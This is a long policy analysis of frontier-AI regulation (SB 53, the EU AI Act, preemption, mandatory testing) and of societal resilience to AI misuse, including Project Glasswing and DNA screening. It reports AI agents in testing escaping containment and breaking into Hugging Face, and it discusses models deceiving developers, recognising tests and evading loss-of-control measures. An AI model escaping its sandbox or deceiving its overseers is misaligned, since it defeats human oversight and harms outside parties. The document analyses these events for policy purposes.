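Most of the capacities on Winter and Bullock's list concern information. Developers would publish what they can safely disclose and report more sensitive matters to an agency, and independent auditors would later check both. The US government proposed such a reporting rule under President Biden, but abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, secure channels for sharing information between agencies and allies, more government testing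 of models, and standards to prevent the theft of model weights (trained parameters). Governments would have to hire far more experts. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding that its American counterpart receives, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

The word "radical" refers to the spending. They think a measure that might help a society through a change on this scale is worth paying for even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They are much less willing to burden innovation. They also left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

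Winter and Bullock's strategy keeps a government's choice of rules open, but it lets AI development continue, which can also remove choices, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. They reply that restrictions in democracies would not necessarily reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue development. Their fourth premise, that building an agency takes years, also creates a difficulty, because passing the law the agency will enforce may take years too. By their count, only 27 bills became US law in 2023. They partly address this by recommending conditional rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which take effect only when a trigger occurs.

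The third design, from George Washington University, is adaptive regulation. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* starts from four common features of new technologies: regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, its outcomes may be extreme, and people may evade the rules or turn against them. For the first two, it recommends reviewing each rule at set intervals and checking whether it worked. Reviews can only draw on events that have already happened, so for extreme outcomes regulators should instead specify the outcome they fear and plan for it through scenarios.

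Reviews at set intervals can catch slow social harms, which may never set off a trigger. But a model's capabilities could jump the month after a review, so a government worried about misuse or loss of control also needs triggers.

### The rules so far

California has the most developed set of rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed. He then convened experts whose work became the basis for a narrower law, SB 53 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025).

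California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, set up internal channels for whistleblowers, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

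Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. If they fail to publish or report, or make materially false statements about their compliance, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

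The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not specify what a good framework contains. Analysts for the California Assembly noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce such risks. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to which companies the law covers, but only legislators can make them.

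Among California's newer laws, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to put both into effect sooner. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the order also asked for proposals to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies, which suggests that the existing laws leave a lot to the companies.

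New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a transparency law adopted in 2026, resemble SB 53. The RAISE Act requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. It covers general-purpose models and places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act, developers can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Winter and Bullock explain that companies following the Code must write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model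 complies with it, and must sometimes send these documents to the European AI Office. American state laws require much less detail but make more of the information public.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. An amending law in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Colorado went further, replacing its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, while Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the original in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State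 AI* (2026).

Under incremental regulation, regulators can loosen rules as well as tighten them, but they are supposed to base either change on evidence. Both governments changed these rules before they took effect, so neither had any evidence of how the rules worked in practice.

### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models by the beginning of December 2026. Its clearest decision was to leave the states free to legislate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

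The White House also intervened in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a transparency bill much like SB 53. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it.

In June 2026, a bipartisan AI draft in the US House of Representatives proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, two of its backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Like SB 53, the bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, but the Commerce Department could adjust the threshold without a new law. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework and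 report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire government-licensed auditors.

The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan began rewriting it in November, after her party won both houses of Congress, to allow stricter state laws.

Whether federal law should override state AI laws matters a good deal to incremental regulation, because states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. The technology industry objects to the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. It also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this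 figure depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity and AI adoption.

Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually take charge of frontier models. They object to removing state laws before a federal law replaces them, since Congress might then pass nothing for years. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration, proposed a compromise in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Congress would require transparency from large developers and, in return, bar new state laws on certain AI topics for three years while everyone learned more. Fiefia objects to a freeze that long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

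### Have the rules changed anything?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most of the evidence about it is secret. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The state shares them with the governor and legislators, but may first remove whatever companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of the incidents in 2027, in anonymised, aggregate form. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed or whether the state has done anything useful with them.

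The published frameworks are weak evidence that state laws have changed how companies behave. Winter and Bullock observe that the laws mostly require documents similar to those frontier companies were already producing voluntarily, and Ball says the same of his own proposal. The laws do make it harder for a company to stop publishing such documents, and they may affect newcomers more.

There is better evidence that if-then commitments can affect what companies do. The developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 did so before SB 53 took effect, and they acted on uncertain evidence, as a cautious trigger requires. Nobody has measured whether the safeguards prevented an attack.

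SB 53's first hard test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't obvious that SB 53 would require a developer to report such an event. The law treats losing control of a model as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls, but it may not apply to this kind of escape. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting as high. In his September order, Newsom asked for a definition that would clearly include attacks like this one.

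In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that it was one of at least 80 incidents and that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which apply to all businesses. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports on the hack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

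Whatever the court decides, the suit is discouraging for anyone who hoped SB 53 would keep the state informed. Bonta's office relied on subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the office's claim that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents. If that is true, the state's chief law officer still lacked basic facts about a loss of control months after it happened, even though a reporting law was in force. OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to.

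The improvements OpenAI describes came after a public attack and under threat of legal action, so they are poor evidence of the effect of disclosure rules. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because SB 53 covers every developer above its threshold that does business in the state. The summaries due in 2027 will help only if they are detailed enough to show which incidents led a company or the state to act.

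### Is the cycle too slow?

California has moved faster than Congress, but it still took more than a year after the veto of SB 1047 to bring its replacement, SB 53, into force. After the July attack, Newsom ordered a review in September, and his advisers reported in November. Legislators could not propose new bills until December 7, and any resulting law will take longer. By comparison, based on estimates by Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in the year before SB 53 took effect.

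A rule can also go out of date before anyone can revise it. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Winter and Bullock cite this case to argue that legislatures should let an agency define which models a law covers. An agency could have updated the threshold far faster than legislators could have passed a new bill. They concede that this gives unelected officials more power, and that the US Supreme Court has been limiting how much authority Congress can delegate.

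Conditional rules, which take effect when specified events occur, could save more time because legislators would settle their disagreements before an emergency. SB 53 has no such rules, so its duties stay the same until legislators amend it, however alarming the incident reports are. The criticism that regulation is slow therefore applies to SB 53 as written, but a law with conditional rules could allow a much faster response.

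Even a law with automatic triggers would work only if testers detected a dangerous capability before people could misuse it, and the stricter rule took effect before the model spread. Both conditions are harder to meet with open-weight models and with models that can recognise a test.

### Do disclosure rules have any teeth?

The fines under SB 53 are small for the companies that face them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's heavier duties, would lose at most 0.2% of that revenue for a violation. Since the law sets no standard for the frameworks, a developer can comply by honestly describing weak precautions. Promising little may even be legally safer, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague commitment.

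Supporters answer that disclosure makes other kinds of pressure possible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 forbids developers to lie about their catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can therefore test claims that were once only voluntary promises. Employees can report dangers with some protection from retaliation, although Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's new protections cover only staff who work on catastrophic risk.

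Ball replies instead that detailed government rules for reducing frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved, and that ordinary liability law already punishes careless companies. The California suit gives this some support, since the state found general legal grounds to sue within four months of the attack. A court can order changes that go well beyond a $1 million fine. But courts act only after harm has occurred, so liability and disclosure together are a reasonable policy only for harms that a society can survive and repair.

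### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supported transparency laws as an early step, and in June 2026 he called for regulation that goes beyond them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could foresee biological weapons and misbehaving AI as possible dangers, but not what form they would take or how best to test for them. He argues that detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the most serious risks. In his view, transparency laws would provide the evidence needed to write better rules, and they were about as much as most policymakers would accept.

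Amodei thinks there is now evidence that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. He expects biological risks to follow soon. He therefore proposes regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. This body could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

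Amodei would limit the blocking power to these four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He would save harsher controls for when AI systems are more like weapons-grade nuclear material than aircraft, which he thinks may happen fairly soon.

This is incremental regulation as its supporters describe it, with disclosure first and binding rules once the danger becomes clear. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what evidence would be enough, so supporters of gradual regulation could look at the same model and disagree about whether it was time for the next step. Winter and Bullock also discussed Mythos Preview, two months before Amodei's essay. They noted that releasing a similarly capable model without warning would probably have been legal and might have done serious harm, but they used this only to argue for better whistleblower protection.

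Amodei also has a commercial interest, because required testing would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. But the government could use the same power to block Anthropic's products, and the computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

The proposal would rely heavily on the testers. Private auditors depend on the companies they examine for access and future work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A government can reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, but it then needs enough expertise to choose them well, and Winter and Bullock say governments lack that expertise.

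Rules that apply only when a model is released can also come too late. A power to block releases might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, and at least one of the models behind them had not been released. To prevent such escapes, rules have to cover training and internal testing, as California's advisers recommended in November.

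## How does resilience work, and has it kept pace with AI-enabled attacks?

Rules for developers can't stop every dangerous capability from spreading. A company may break them, a thief may copy a model, or a developer in another country may publish an equivalent one. Resilience is meant to limit the harm once a capability has spread. It adds safeguards to email systems, hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers rather than to AI models, so it can help even when nobody knows which model an attacker is using.

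### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Licensing and the safeguards built into models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the last three.

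In one of their examples, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient) to employees of an arms manufacturer. If an employee gives him access to the company's computers, he can sell its secrets to a foreign state, which might copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details from strangers, and the police can make punishment a credible threat.

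Defense means preparing for the emails to arrive anyway. The company trains its staff to recognise them and installs software that flags suspicious messages. It also lets very few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so deceiving one person isn't enough to gain access.

Remedy means limiting the harm once the thief has the files. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which to trust. Building a weapon also usually takes practical knowledge that no document contains, so the government can give the engineers who have that knowledge good reasons not to work for the buyer.

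These defenses also work against emails that people write, so the money isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people feared. But the defenses have to improve as attacks do. Suppose, for illustration, that avoidance, defense and remedy each halve the expected damage, leaving an eighth of it. If a model then lets criminals send eight times as many equally convincing emails, the damage returns to its original level.

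Bernardi and colleagues expect control over models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Control also hinders legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and vaccine researchers. Bernardi and colleagues still want adaptation to complement control, not replace it.

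As models change, a society has to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they work. Acting on a danger is often harder than recognizing it. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### What resilience would include

Narayanan and Kapoor have a longer list of measures, because they want resilience to be the main policy against catastrophic AI risks. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts the measures into four groups:

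- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and expertise, through research on AI risks, transparency from developers, more technical staff in government and better public understanding of AI.
- Preparing for particular dangers, with early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
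- Spreading access and power, by encouraging competition (including through open-weight models), making AI widely available for defense, and having several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think everyone should be able to accept the first three groups, whatever they believe about AI. They concede that spreading access and power might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Governments can do that with competition policy or the number of regulators, but not with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

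Their case for wide access depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because a company has better access to its own systems than an outsider does. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms and other internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

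In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, an approach he called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. Governments, companies and donors would put money and talent into technologies such as air filtration against airborne disease, faster vaccines, and software that can be mathematically proved free of certain errors. An attacker gains almost nothing from cleaner air, but a model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because a defender can repair the flaws and an attacker can exploit them. Which of them benefits depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they act.

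### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* builds a strategy around that head start. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of capability falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She therefore argues that defenders should use this buffer rather than try to keep the capability from terrorists indefinitely.

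Suppose open-weight models match a new frontier model four months after its release, and defenders need nine months to repair their systems. Attackers then have five months in which the capability is widely available and the repairs are unfinished. If defenders receive the model two months before its release, they finish two months sooner, and that period shrinks to three months. The table counts months from the model's release, and all its figures are illustrative.

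| Situation | Attackers get the capability | Repairs finished | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early access | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 |
| Defenders get access two months early | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 |
| Two months' early access, and repairs take only six months | Month 4 | Month 4 | 0 |
| Two months' early access, but thieves copy the model at release | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 |
| Two months' early access, but a hospital needs 24 months | Month 4 | Month 22 | 18 |

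Early access for a large software company doesn't much help a hospital that takes more than a year to install the company's updates. Publishing an update can even put slow users at greater risk for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaws in the old version.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and she welcomes the usual lag between private frontier models and open-weight ones. Researchers can also forecast capabilities earlier, so defenders can start preparing before the model exists. She thinks the buffer for known biological threats has already begun, because OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them. Her support for delay conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open-weight releases, which give more defenders access to the model but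 leave them less time to prepare.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) that open-weight models take about three months to catch up with the best models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the gap at roughly four to eight months. If repairs take nine months and defenders get no early access, a three-month lag would leave them exposed for six months, and an eight-month lag for one. Both lag estimates describe general ability, so open-weight models may catch up faster or more slowly in a specific skill such as breaking into networks.

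Much less is known about how long repairs take. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how prepared each country is. They distinguish vulnerability (the conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (its ability to respond to a shock and recover) and adaptive capacity (the longer-term policies that reduce the danger). For cyberattacks, they would look at reliance on digital services, how quickly people install updates, and the training of future security staff. For biological attacks, their indicators include population health, stockpiles of medicines and the screening of DNA orders.

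They applied the framework to Australia using public data, and the results pointed to weaknesses in medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. They could not tell whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined "enough". They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. A government would have trouble using existing statistics to tell whether a four-month buffer is sufficient.

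### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to Toner's strategy. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected defenders access instead. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

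The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. These groups support software with public code, much of it maintained by volunteers.

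In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many were in industries thinly represented in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. On that forecast, the first partners had a head start of roughly eight to fourteen months, counted from April, over anyone who might use a rival model released without safeguards.

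The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's later article *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical.

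Repairs were much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 software repairs, or patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7% of the total. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the real number of flaws to be at least five times higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model appearing powerful, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how few flaws had been repaired.

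### Why finding flaws outran fixing them

Anthropic usually has a person reproduce an open-source flaw, judge its severity and check that nobody has already fixed it before reporting it. The maintainers then have to design a patch. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic noted that many reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

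Companies could repair their own code more easily because they employ programmers and don't have to coordinate with outside volunteers. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For open-source projects with few maintainers, a better scanner mainly adds to the list of flaws waiting to be fixed.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the public record since April. The company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2, only 217 of them marked as fixed. The ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early September. Garrity calls this a "staggering failure".

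The comparison exaggerates the failure. The total appears to include every candidate that Anthropic's models have produced, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as unchecked hypotheses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so a sharp rise in duplicates doesn't support Garrity's view that other people are finding and fixing flaws while the reports wait.

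Other parts of his criticism hold up better. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix, so it is weak evidence of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received reports from an automated scanner that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Of 34 published reports, they rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Even if the ledger omits some repairs, 15 new fixes in eight weeks makes it hard to believe that open-source maintainers were catching up.

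Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. Anthropic says secrecy protects users for less time because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It also expects AI to help write the patches. It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

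The new deadline can give attackers the details of a flaw before it is fixed. If a maintainer needs 60 days for a fix, the old rule would have kept the details private throughout, but the new one lets attackers read them for the last 30 days. The shorter deadline protects users if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if it makes maintainers work faster. Some serious reports had already passed the 90-day deadline without being published, so a shorter deadline won't by itself get more flaws fixed.

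### Who was left out, and what attacks followed

About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are among the places that remain poorly defended. Some of these benefit indirectly because they use software from companies that had access, but only after they install the updates.

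In October Anthropic replaced the project with a larger programme that has three levels of access. The first is open to security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and experienced researchers for defensive work. The second lets organisations carry out authorised simulated attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control, and the US government helps vet its members. This widens access considerably, but a school with no security staff has nobody to use it, and probably needs automatic updates and a technician more than a frontier model.

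Evidence about attacks is thin. Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time or that attackers were using different ones. Because the count covers only flaws credited to Anthropic, it can't show whether AI made cyberattacks more common overall. The summer's most prominent AI attack, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from agents that OpenAI was testing, not from criminals who had obtained a powerful model.

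There is also some evidence that Mythos Preview helped staff at a partner bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This single case is weak evidence of how often the model helps to stop fraud.

Project Glasswing supports Toner's claim that a developer can create a useful buffer by holding back a model. But the buffer depended heavily on Anthropic, which chose the first partners, paid for much of their use and set the deadlines for repairs. Another company could have ended the buffer on the first day by releasing a similar model without safeguards.

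### Biology

Biological defenses take longer to build than software patches, and their failure could kill far more people. But an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can act on these requirements without restricting AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material.

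Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable benefit).

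This trial is better evidence than a written virology test because participants had to do the practical work. It suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025. AI may still have helped them, because so few people finished the full sequence that the trial could easily have missed a large change in the completion rate. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more, or the more capable models that companies released in 2026.

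Screening DNA orders can stop attackers whichever AI model they use. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it denies attackers a material they need.

Screening still has large gaps. In a test made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A US framework from the same year, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even the original framework bound only buyers who received federal funding.

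AI can also weaken DNA screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked privately with the software's makers on a patch, and the patched software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This was a small adaptation buffer, and it succeeded partly because only a few companies supply the software. Patching doesn't help with DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders.

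Toner would also use the buffer for broader preparations, such as vaccines that work against many strains of influenza, factories that can quickly increase production, stockpiles of protective equipment, and monitoring to detect outbreaks early. She presents these as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert. Most would be worth having against natural pandemics too, so it is puzzling that governments haven't already paid for more of them.

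### Why governments underinvest

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation in May 2026 was that resilience requires too many people to cooperate. Legislators have to pass laws and provide money. Agencies have to work together, build warning systems and get information to hospitals, schools and companies, which then have to act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government does this badly because decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened it. They saw no concrete federal action even on measures that most sides support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

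Restricting AI companies looks easier than building resilience, because a president can impose some restrictions alone and the costs fall mainly on the companies that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to repair the ordinary process of government, which would also help with future technologies. They warn that neglecting resilience may force governments into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

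This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because it would be too hard for governments to enforce. If the same governments are too slow to prepare hospitals and power grids, resilience has a feasibility problem too. Repairing a dysfunctional legislature could take decades, while the measured lags for open-weight models are months long.

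Some measures are harder to carry out than others. A DNA screening law would apply to a fairly small number of suppliers, and a government could pay for repairs to the most important open-source projects without reorganising itself. Improving security at every school and hospital is much harder. Project Glasswing began with the easier part, since a few large companies maintain software that billions of people use. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be best placed to run such work in the medium term.

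### The limits against loss of control

Everything so far assumes that a person is misusing AI and that society has other AI systems it can trust. Toner doesn't extend her argument to loss of control over AI. She writes that people have long experience of adapting when new technology gives criminals better tools, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

The adaptation buffer depends on a delay between a capability's first appearance and its spread to attackers. If the AI system is itself the attacker, there may be no delay. It could escape while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Giving defenders early access wouldn't help, because they would be using the system they needed to defend against.

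Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one kind of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. To avoid this, regulators could ban automation in the most sensitive roles until a system had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. As a defense, people would audit important decisions or keep the final say, as a 2023 bill in the US Congress proposed for launching nuclear weapons. The remedy would be a public agency that removes harmful AI systems from positions of power, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

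These measures make sense while people can still enforce them but, like a kill switch, may no longer work once people have lost control. Bernardi and colleagues see a related danger in the audits, because AI systems may produce work that people can't check unaided, leading the auditors to rely on AI too.

Supporters of resilience can reply that loss of control needn't be total. An escaped system still has to break into computers and obtain money or materials, and repaired software and screened DNA orders would hinder it as they hinder criminals. This argument works well for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which people contained. It weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people and tools defending against them, because defenders can repair only the weaknesses they know about.

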